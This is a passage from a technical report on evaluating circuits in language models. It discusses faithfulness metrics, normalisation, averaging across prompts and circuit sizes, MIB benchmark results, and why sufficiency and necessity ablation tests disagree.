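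Probability difference is convenient when a task has many right answers. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses it for Greater-Than. If the start year is 1741, the score is the total probability of 42 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 41. The paper uses logit difference where there is one right and one wrong answer, as in IOI. But probabilities saturate. If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of $L$ corresponds to a probability difference of $\tanh(L/2)$, which is 0.995 for $L = 6$ and 0.964 for $L = 4$. A circuit that reduces the logit difference from 6 to 4 therefore loses a third of it but keeps 97% of the probability difference.

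KL divergence doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any task, and it also registers when a circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistakes. But it counts changes among words unrelated to the task, and it is never negative, so it can't distinguish a circuit that does better than the model from one that does worse. Rounding can also make it infinite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, got infinite values for Pythia-160M because some very small probabilities rounded to zero, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

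Accuracy stays the same while the right answer's lead over other words shrinks, then drops all at once when another word overtakes it. It also depends on which words the right answer is compared with. *MIB* reports that Llama-3.1 8B gets 71% on IOI if the right name has to score higher than every other word, but 100% if it only has to score higher than the other name. The model always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but it often ranks some other word above both.

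Some researchers report several metrics. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, uses KL divergence for faithfulness, and top-1, top-5 and top-10 accuracy plus the average probability of the right word for sufficiency. Using several metrics exposes cases like P and Q, but the worse of two circuits can still score better on several metrics, as a later section describes.

### The zero point

The simplest score is the plain ratio $v(C)/v(N)$, the circuit's performance divided by the full model's. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a plain ratio. It gives the circuit credit for any preference that remains when every component under study is ablated, which the circuit did nothing to produce. The *normalised* ratio subtracts that remainder:

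$$f(C) = \frac{v(C) - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}.$$

A score of 0 now means that the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 still means that it matches the model. Hanna and colleagues used this normalisation in their comparison because the metrics for their six tasks had different ranges. They set the zero point at the full model's performance on the corrupted prompts. In their setup this equals the empty circuit's performance, because replacing every edge's activation with its corrupted value gives the same result as running the corrupted prompt. Under mean or zero ablation the two can differ, so the researcher has to run the empty circuit separately.

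The zero point can move the score considerably. Let the full model score 3.0 and the circuit 2.0. The plain ratio is 67%. If the empty circuit scores −1.0, the normalised ratio is 3.0/4.0 = 75%, and if it scores 0.5, the ratio is 1.5/2.5 = 60%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$1 - f(C) = \frac{v(N) - v(C)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}.$$

The circuit's output falls short of the model's by 1.0 in every case, but the score measures this gap relative to the distance between the model's output and the empty circuit's. The same gap therefore lowers the score less when the empty circuit's output is further below the model's. If the empty circuit's output were −17, this circuit would score 95%.

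The example holds $v(C)$ fixed, which isn't possible in a real experiment because changing the replacement value affects the circuit-only run as well as the empty circuit. If the normalised score then changes, either one could be the cause, so a paper should report $v(C)$, $v(N)$ and $v(\varnothing)$ alongside the ratio.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the score. In IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The empty circuit then scores near zero, and the two ratios nearly agree. In subject-verb agreement, they change "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet", which calls for the opposite answer. If the full model scores 3 and the empty circuit −3, a circuit with no preference between "is" and "are" gets 50%, so a 50% on this task isn't comparable to a 50% on IOI.

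(For KL divergence the plain ratio is useless, since the full model's distance from itself is zero. The normalised ratio becomes one minus the circuit's divergence divided by the empty circuit's.)

### Scores above 100% and below 0%

As in the Paris model, neither ratio has to stay between 0 and 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does, which counts against its faithfulness. This usually happens because the ablation has removed components that oppose the right answer (discussed in a later section), but the replacement values can also push towards the right answer.

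A negative score on the plain ratio means that the circuit ranks the wrong answer above the right one, assuming that the full model ranks the right one higher. On the normalised ratio, it means that the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. For example, if the full model is at 3.0 and the empty circuit is at 0.5, a circuit at 0.2 still ranks the right answer higher but has a normalised score of −12%. If the empty circuit is at −1.0 instead, a circuit at −0.5 ranks the wrong answer higher but has a normalised score of +12.5%.

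*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative ratios instead of rounding them up to zero, because the sign carries information. This is better than rounding, which hides the difference between a circuit that does nothing and one that does harm, and inflates any average that includes the score. Capping scores at 100% would similarly hide overshooting.

On a single prompt, the ratio can also turn negative because the model is wrong. If the model scores −0.5 and the circuit scores 1.0, the plain ratio is −200%, even though the circuit gives the right answer.

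### Averaging first or dividing first

With more than one prompt, a researcher can average the model's and the circuit's values and then divide, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. The results may be very different. Take three prompts and, for simplicity, an empty circuit at zero:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 2.70 |
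| Circuit | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 2.57 |
| Ratio | 80% | 90% | 900% | 357% |

Averaging first gives 2.57/2.70 = 95%, and dividing first gives 357%. Both are averages of the same three ratios, but they weight the prompts differently. Dividing first weights them equally, while averaging first weights each prompt by the full model's value, so prompt 3, where that value is close to zero, gets a weight of about 1%.

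The 95% is also misleading. The circuit falls short by 0.8 and 0.4 on the first two prompts and overshoots by 0.8 on the third, so most of the error cancels. The absolute gaps add up to 2.0, which is 25% of the model's total of 8.1. A near-zero denominator can't inflate this figure, opposite errors can't cancel in it, and it takes no extra compute.

Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing. When Miller and colleagues reversed the order, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially. They also found that the score was consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second, so the average also depends on the mix of word orders in the dataset.

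Scores varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the prompts) up to about 50 percentage points wide and a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average, since a high-variance circuit may have been selected partly because its errors cancel out. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

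### Extreme scores on single prompts

Wu and colleagues looked into where the extreme scores come from. They work with *unfaithfulness*, the distance of the normalised ratio from 1:

$$U = |1 - f(C)| = \frac{|v(N) - v(C)|}{|v(N) - v(\varnothing)|},$$

computed here for one prompt at a time. An obvious suspicion is that a circuit found by averaging over many prompts fits some of them badly. To rule this out, they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, using a gradient-based method that scores edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The scores still varied wildly. In GPT-2 small, on sentences that begin like "The keys from the cabinets", most prompts had low unfaithfulness with circuits of about 826 edges, but one reached 20.

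On that prompt, the score was 0.267 with only 31 edges and rose to about 80 in a larger circuit. Restoring more of the model made the match worse, which is a reversal, but a less dramatic one than it looks. Wu and colleagues measured this task by probability difference, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the numerator can't exceed 2 and an unfaithfulness of 80 requires a denominator of 0.025 or less. The full model hardly distinguished the clean prompt from the corrupted one, and the score divided the circuit's error by that difference.

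The same pattern held across prompts. Those with the smallest denominators tended to have the worst unfaithfulness, but the raw gap $|v(N) - v(C)|$ tended to be larger on prompts with large denominators. So the prompts with the worst ratios were generally not the ones where the circuit's output was furthest from the model's. Wu and colleagues found broadly the same correlations on IOI and Greater-Than and in Pythia-160M, though many were not significant. On Greater-Than, the trend in the raw gap appeared only after they excluded the prompts with the strongest behaviour.

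A small denominator can magnify a reversal on a single prompt but can't create one. The denominator doesn't depend on the circuit, so a rise from 0.267 to 80 means the raw gap grew about 300-fold, from almost nothing. Averaging ratios across prompts, however, can create a reversal. Suppose a larger circuit scores 3.8, 3.9 and 1.1 on the three prompts above. The total gap falls from 2.0 to 1.3, so the larger circuit is closer to the model overall, but the average unfaithfulness rises from 2.8 to 3.4, entirely because of prompt 3. Averaging before dividing doesn't help in this case. The score goes from 95% to 109% because the larger circuit's errors, though smaller, no longer cancel.

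### The pessimistic score

To get a smoother curve, Wu and colleagues define *pessimistic* unfaithfulness. For a circuit of $m$ edges, it is the worst score at that size or any larger size:

$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{m' \ge m} U(m').$$

In practice they take the maximum over the sizes they tested. The 31-edge circuit now scores about 80 instead of 0.267.

They argue that a match on one prompt is weak evidence that a circuit performs the same computation as the model. A small circuit may compute something quite different and happen to agree with the model on that prompt, as two curves can cross without being similar. Adding edges may bring the circuit closer to the model in general while moving it further away on that prompt. On this view the 0.267 was luck, and the pessimistic score discounts it.

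That is a reasonable way to discount lucky small circuits, but it makes the score useless for studying non-monotonic effects, because $\bar{U}$ can never rise as the circuit grows. Every size below the peak gets the peak's value, so the curve no longer shows that the 31-edge circuit matched the model, or which added edges broke the match. Those edges might include an opposing component, or one of two components that only work together. A reversal also calls into question the assumption that a circuit with more edges is closer to the model's real algorithm. Researchers who plot $\bar{U}$ should plot $U$ beside it.

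### Is the variance benign?

Wu and colleagues call the variation across prompts "largely benign", while Miller and colleagues consider it a serious shortcoming of the IOI circuit. The two positions are partly about different prompts. Near-zero denominators convincingly explain scores in the tens of thousands of percent, but they explain a wide interquartile range much less well, because that range leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the prompts. On a prompt with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, a swing of 50 percentage points is a substantial change of 1.8 in the logit difference.

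Wu and colleagues' own explanation also allows for real defects in the circuit. They find that a few edges account for much of the model's behaviour when that behaviour is strong. When it is weak, those edges contribute much less, while the long tail of other edges contributes about as much as before. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore omits a larger share of the behaviour on weak prompts, even if the omitted behaviour is slight.

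They recommend averaging first, partly because weak prompts then distort the score less, and partly because most search methods average their edge scores over prompts and so optimise for the summed behaviour. This is a good reason to prefer 95% to 357% as a headline number. But averaging first hides errors that cancel, which is Miller and colleagues' concern. A plot of $v(C)$ against $v(N)$ with one dot per prompt addresses both problems, because weak prompts fall near the origin and real failures fall far from the diagonal.

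Another option is to drop weak prompts before the test. For a task in which the model names a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), Hanna and colleagues excluded prompts on which GPT-2 small's probability difference was below 0.1, which left 198 prompts. Excluding weak prompts avoids the tiny denominators, but any claim about the circuit then covers only prompts that the model handles fairly well.

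### Averaging over circuit sizes

A search method usually ranks all edges by importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. To compare methods without depending on that decision, MIB measures $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve. It offers two summaries because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help with a task and finding all those that affect it:

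$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

Opposing components are where the two part ways. In the Paris model (A +3, R +1, B −2), one can add the parts in order of their signed effect or of its magnitude:

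| Order | $f$ with 0, 1, 2 and 3 parts | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: A, R, B | 0, 1.5, 2, 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Magnitude: A, B, R | 0, 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Leaving B until last raises CPR and worsens CMD, since every circuit without B outperforms the model. MIB therefore uses signed scores to build the circuits for CPR and magnitudes to build the circuits for CMD, so the CPR and CMD reported for one method usually describe two different sets of circuits. For a single set, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so a method listed with a CPR of 2.39 and a CMD of 0.01 has not found one set of circuits that achieves both.

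Both integrals give most of their weight to large circuits, because half of the horizontal axis lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100% of the edges. Circuits that recover nothing up to 50% of the edges still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75 from the straight line between that point and the full model. These are almost exactly the scores of random circuits. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% onwards would get a CMD of about 0.03, close to the best published values. Yet Hanna and colleagues, for example, were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, because people can hope to understand circuits that small.

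Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, make this objection and propose a *circuit recognition score*, which measures the area on a logarithmic size axis so that small circuits count for more. They show two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one that rises early and one that rises late and then overshoots. The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, while the early one scores better on the new measure.

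MIB also counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of whole nodes look large. They tend to score badly partly because of this counting rule.

### Current results

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, summarise. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. These are scores for IOI on the private test set, with MIB's own baselines for comparison:

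| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.39 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid-Ens (2025 entry) | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Sign-aware selection (2025 entry) | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| IPE (2025 entry) | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

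Exact edge patching ablates each edge separately and measures the effect. EAP-IG-inputs approximates those effects with gradients, and it had the best average on both scores among MIB's baselines. UGS trains a mask over all the edges at once to match the full model's output. Its importance scores are never negative, so signed and magnitude selection pick the same edges, and both of its columns describe the same circuits. A faithful set of circuits should have a CPR near 1 and a CMD near 0, yet UGS ranks well below most of the other methods on CPR alone.

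Hybrid-Ens averages the edge scores of four methods and had the strongest CPR results. The sign-aware entry did especially well on CMD. Its designers noticed that an edge's estimated effect can be positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another, so they resampled the data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the most positive edges and chose the rest by magnitude. However, this entry did worse than EAP-IG-inputs on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. IPE, which scores whole paths, was among the best on GPT-2 and close to random on Qwen. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the metric. Many model-task combinations also have no entries, so the averages across tasks are hard to compare.

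In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) changed how gradients pass through attention and normalisation so that the estimates account for components that compensate for each other. Their method, GIM, reached an average CPR of 2.13 on the public test set, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD was about as good as that of EAP-IG-inputs. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not when edges are selected without regard to sign.

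They describe the higher CPR as greater faithfulness, but in the narrower sense used here, it is closer to the opposite. Circuits with an average CPR of 2.13 must have an average CMD of at least 1.13, which puts them further from the full model than random circuits are. A high CPR is good evidence that a method can find the components that promote the right answer, but not that those components by themselves behave like the model.

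Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr, a recent method whose IOI circuits in GPT-2 considerably overshoot the full model. JuntaLearner scores edges or heads by ablating them in sets. A single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr's released circuits on MIB's CMD.

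## Why sufficiency and necessity tests disagree

The scores in the previous section came almost entirely from circuit-only runs, but a circuit-removed run often leads to a different conclusion about the same circuit. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. They attribute this to redundant pathways and representations spread over many components. Two toy models show how such structure makes the tests disagree.

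### Redundant paths and jointly required parts

A hypothetical model has a logit difference of 3 when intact and 0 when fully ablated. In the OR version, either of two paths produces the full 3 points, and having both adds nothing. In the AND version, the 3 points appear only when two parts both work. In each version, a researcher finds one of the two and claims it is the circuit.

In the OR model, the claimed path scores 3 by itself, so its sufficiency is 3/3 = 100%. Ablating it leaves the other path, which also scores 3, so its necessity is 1 − 3/3 = 0%. In the AND model, the claimed part scores 0 by itself, and ablating it reduces the model's score to 0, so its sufficiency is 0% and its necessity is 100%. Each claim gets a perfect score on one test even though it leaves out half of the mechanism.

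Starting from a corrupted prompt instead of a clean one doesn't help:

| Starting run | Intervention | What it tests | Score if the claim is true | OR: one path | AND: one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Sufficiency | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Necessity | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | Sufficiency | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | Necessity | 0 | 3 | 0 |

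In every test, the OR model scores 3 and the AND model scores 0, so each claim passes two tests and fails two.

The size of the disagreement has a simple meaning. Let sufficiency be the normalised ratio $f(C)$ from the previous section, and put necessity on the same scale:

$$g(C) = \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus C)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}.$$

Subtracting gives

$$f(C) - g(C) = \frac{v(C) + v(N \setminus C) - v(N) - v(\varnothing)}{v(N) - v(\varnothing)}.$$

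The numerator is zero whenever the contributions of the circuit and the rest of the model are additive, so the difference between the two scores measures how much the two parts interact. This difference is +1 for the OR claim, where the parts duplicate each other, and −1 for the AND claim, where neither works without the other.

In the Paris model from the first section, the score is the sum of the parts' contributions, so the two tests agree on every possible circuit, even though the model has a reversal. The tests disagree in the OR and AND models, but both models are monotone, meaning that keeping more parts never lowers the score. They can therefore explain why the tests disagree, but not why ablating more sometimes does less damage.

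The tests can agree even when components interact, because opposite interactions can cancel. Suppose a model contains one OR pair and one AND pair, each worth 3 points, and the claimed circuit has one member of each. The circuit alone scores 3 out of 6. Ablating it also leaves 3, from the other member of the OR pair. Both tests give 50%, as they would if the circuit independently contributed half the score.

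### Noising and denoising

Many papers describe these experiments by their direction. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and *denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run. The first section's rule that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency also appears in the main text of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field.

This is correct for the activations that the researcher overwrites. But a circuit-only run overwrites everything except the circuit. Noising the rest of the model therefore tests whether the circuit is *sufficient*, and denoising the rest of the model tests whether the circuit is *necessary*. A paper that reports a noising result has to specify which set it noised, or the reader can't know which claim the result supports. (The words are easy to mix up. In its OR example, *How to use and interpret activation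 patching* twice writes "denoising" where it means noising.)

Direction also affects what a search finds when it patches one component at a time. In the OR model, denoising either path restores the behaviour, but noising either path changes nothing because the other is still clean. In the AND model, noising either part destroys the behaviour, but denoising either part does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. Real transformers contain both patterns. A late head that depends on an early one behaves like AND, and parallel heads that do the same job behave like OR.

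Denoising can also succeed by restoring much less than the whole circuit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising one component at a time identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the earlier steps.

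The paper calls such a set a *cross-section* of the circuit. The same thing happens with edges. Restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron brings "Prize" back, but keeping "Prize" while noising everything else also requires leaving the connection from the head to the neuron clean. This is an example of the difference noted earlier between restoring a circuit and running it alone. The two experiments gave the same numbers in the table above only because the toy parts don't feed into each other.

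### Searching in both directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use AND and OR to explain why standard searches find circuits that do badly in the circuit-removed run. (They call the result of that run "completeness", but here the word has Wang and colleagues' meaning.) They sort the edges that enter a node into three kinds of *gate*. The inputs to an AND gate have an effect only if all are present, the inputs to an OR gate have their full effect if any one is present, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes separately.

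They built the AND, OR and ADDER gates in a tiny transformer with two attention heads. For AND and OR, each head outputs 1, and the next step receives $x$, the sum of the outputs from intact heads. The AND gate computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it gives 1 if both heads are intact and 0 otherwise. The OR gate computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which gives 1 unless both heads are ablated. For the ADDER gate, the heads output 1 and 1.5, and the sum passes through unchanged.

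Chen and colleagues derive two results:

- Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, but not all the edges of OR gates. Denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates, but not all the edges of AND gates.
- The smallest circuit with the best circuit-only score contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best circuit-removed score contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate.

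Their example adds the output of an AND gate, with inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$, to the output of an OR gate, with inputs $A_3$ and $A_4$. Suppose each gate is worth 1 point:

| Circuit | Score alone | Score of the rest | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1, A_2, A_3$ | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| $A_1, A_3, A_4$ | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| All four | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will keep three edges and discard a redundant path, because adding the fourth edge would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. This partly explains why small circuits so rarely pass both tests.

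Which path survives depends on the algorithm. ACDC, a greedy search, ablates edges one at a time and leaves each one ablated if that has no effect. It discards whichever of $A_3$ and $A_4$ it tries first, and then has to keep the other. EdgePruning, which trains a mask over all the edges, also keeps one of the two, depending on the mask's initial values. EAP, a gradient method that scores each edge with all the others intact, finds neither.

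As a remedy, Chen and colleagues search in both directions at once. For ACDC, they add an edge's noising effect to its denoising effect before comparing the sum with the threshold. For EAP, they add the two gradient estimates, and for EdgePruning they average two separately trained masks. In this report's notation, the noising half of their objective pushes $v(C)$ towards $v(N)$, and the denoising half pushes $v(N \setminus C)$ towards $v(\varnothing)$. The combined search therefore optimises for both sufficiency and necessity.

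Experiments on GPT-2 small compared combined, noising-only and denoising-only circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task ("Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves"). Ablating a combined circuit did more damage than ablating a noising-only circuit of the same size, and the difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones for ACDC and EdgePruning, and clearly more faithful for EAP, while denoising-only circuits were less faithful.

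The combined search was also more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of noising-only circuits from EdgePruning differed on about 90 more edges than pairs of combined circuits did. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This pattern would make sense if EdgePruning and ACDC select arbitrarily between redundant paths and EAP misses those paths altogether.

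When the two searches are compared, edges found only by noising are labeled AND, those found only by denoising are labeled OR, and those found by both are labeled ADDER. In the IOI circuit, the AND edges into a head mostly came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. OR edges mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

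These patterns make sense, but the number of edges of each type depends heavily on the search algorithm. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three types, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges. The labels also depend on circuit size. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabelled as AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but the share of OR edges still depends partly on the algorithm.

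### Circuits that don't fit the gates

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. As they describe these gates, adding an input never reduces the output, so any circuit built only from them is monotone. Such a circuit can't contain an opposing component, like the negative name movers in IOI, or an exclusive-or, like the toy network of Hadad and colleagues.

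One way to rescue the claim is to let ADDER edges make negative contributions. Exclusive-or then becomes

$$A_1 + A_2 - 2\,(A_1 \wedge A_2),$$

where each $A$ is 1 or 0, and one can in fact write any function of which parts are intact as a sum of AND terms with positive and negative weights. But with negative weights, the results about minimal circuits no longer hold. Take three parts that contribute 3, 1 and −1. The model scores 3, and so does the first part by itself, so the smallest faithful circuit omits two ADDER edges that it is supposed to contain.

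The method also mislabels the edges of an exclusive-or as ADDER. Changing one input flips the output whether the other input is clean or corrupted, so noising and denoising each find both edges. Ablating the two edges together would reveal the mistake, because two flips cancel while two additive effects accumulate.

Chen and colleagues ran a joint ablation of this kind on the IOI circuit. They removed either one or two edges entering the same node, 30 times for each node, and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. So the labels seem to describe the typical edge in that circuit, though a minority of nodes could behave differently without this showing in the pooled results.

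A monotone mechanism can also make the combined search fail. Suppose that three heads, P, Q and R, each supply half the signal that a later node needs, so any two of them are enough. AND and OR gates can express this, but only by using every head in two gates: (P and Q) or (P and R) or (Q and R). If a greedy search starts with P, noising P changes nothing because Q and R remain, and denoising P changes nothing because P alone is too weak. The search therefore discards P, then keeps Q and R because both now matter.

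The resulting circuit, {Q, R}, is 100% sufficient. It is also 100% necessary, since the model can't do the task with P alone. It passes all four tests in the table above even though it omits P, a third of the mechanism.

### Testing the subsets in between

Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion detects this error because it compares the circuit with the model after removing every possible subset $K$ of the circuit from both. With $K = \varnothing$, the gap between them is $|v(C) - v(N)|$, which is the faithfulness test. With $K = C$, it is $|v(\varnothing) - v(N \setminus C)|$, which is the circuit-removed test. The two standard tests are therefore the extreme cases of completeness, and they leave every subset in between untested. For the circuit {Q, R}, $K$ = {Q} is enough to reveal the error, because the circuit then has only R and fails, while the model still has P and R and succeeds.

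Wang and colleagues chose subsets of their 26-head IOI circuit in three ways: they drew ten at random, removed whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and ran a greedy search that built $K$ one head at a time to maximize the gap. The random subsets and whole classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87%, by coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues left open what they had in common.

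"Interpretability in the Wild" compares its full circuit with a naive one made of the most obvious heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone choosing by faithfulness and size would pick the naive circuit.

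Ablating random subsets or whole classes of heads easily exposed the naive circuit's incompleteness, because the model kept far more of its performance than the naive circuit did. When the ablated set $K$ is the name movers, for instance, the naive circuit has no heads left to copy the name. The model still has backup heads, and Wang and colleagues found that its logit difference fell by only 5% when they ablated all three name movers. But for the sets found by greedy search, the naive circuit and the full circuit had similarly large gaps from the model's performance.

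The greedy search shows that neither circuit is complete, but it doesn't show that the 26-head circuit is any better than the 13-head one. Testing random subsets and whole classes does distinguish the two circuits, but the 26-head circuit would have passed if those had been the only tests.

Uniformly random subsets are also a weaker test than they seem, because a subset drawn this way from 26 heads nearly always contains around 13 of them. Ten draws are therefore very unlikely to include a set of two or three heads. Removing 13 heads may also break both the circuit and the model, in which case the gap is small only because both have failed. It would be better to draw the size of the subset first and then the heads, and to report $v(N \setminus K)$ beside each gap.

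Chen and colleagues, following earlier work, skip the subset test and report only the circuit-removed run, arguing that too small a sample of subsets gives unreliable results. This takes less compute and is easier to reproduce, but {Q, R} would pass it.

### How much damage shows necessity?

Testing whether a circuit is necessary by removing it requires a standard for how far performance must fall. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), which studies how GPT-2 Medium completes syllogisms, defines a circuit as necessary if ablating its heads decreases performance. This standard is easy to meet, because ablating almost any large set of heads lowers performance somewhat.

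Li and Subramani raise the bar with the necessity score mentioned earlier, which subtracts the damage from ablating a random control set of the same size and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

Suppose the intact model's accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 30% when the circuit is removed and to 50% when a control set of the same size is removed. The plain formula gives a score of $1 - 30/80 \approx 63\%$. The controlled score is $(50 - 30)/80 = 25\%$, which is lower because removing any set of that size would have done much of the damage.

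Li and Subramani found clearly positive necessity for circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers on five of their six tasks, including IOI, addition and two sets of school science questions. Necessity was low on the sixth, Boolean logic. Neuron circuits had higher necessity overall, but they also failed on Boolean logic, and ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. A likely reason for the IOI result is that neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, whereas much of the known IOI mechanism is in attention heads.

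Even the controlled score doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. As described earlier, ablating another task's head-and-layer circuit hurt almost as much as ablating the task's own. To find out why, Li and Subramani separated the components shared by each pair of tasks' circuits from those exclusive to one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of its own accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

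In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and 3 attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of those heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the token that marks the start of the text as to the body of the prompt, a common pattern in heads with nothing relevant to attend to. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence that the shared components do general-purpose work. A layer that does general-purpose work is in an AND relation with every task. It is therefore necessary for IOI, but finding it explains very little about how the model does IOI.

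A second difficulty is that a low score for the rest of the model may not be evidence in the circuit's favor. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to one prompt and scores them by $1 - \min(U, 1)$, where $U$ is the unfaithfulness from the previous section. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct averaged about 0.6. The remaining edges scored between 0.1 and 0.2 on MMLU and on a set of science questions, about as low as random circuits. Wu and Barez count this as evidence that their circuits are necessary.

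But the remaining edges scored badly whichever search method had found the circuit, even when the circuit itself was unfaithful. Wu and Barez explain that a circuit and the rest of the model can both score low if neither is the precise combination of edges that reproduces the behaviour. This explanation is reasonable and is another example of the AND case, but it also means that this test can't separate their faithful circuits from the unfaithful ones.

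The score suits necessity tests poorly because it penalises deviations in both directions. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit, the rest of the model gets the worst possible score of 0 whether its own logit difference is 0 or 6. At 0, the result suggests that the behaviour needs the circuit. At 6, it doesn't, because the rest of the model prefers the right answer twice as strongly as the full model does. A researcher who wants to claim necessity should report $v(N \setminus C)$ directly, along with the same value when a random set of equal size takes the place of $C$.

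### From "a sufficient circuit" to "the mechanism"

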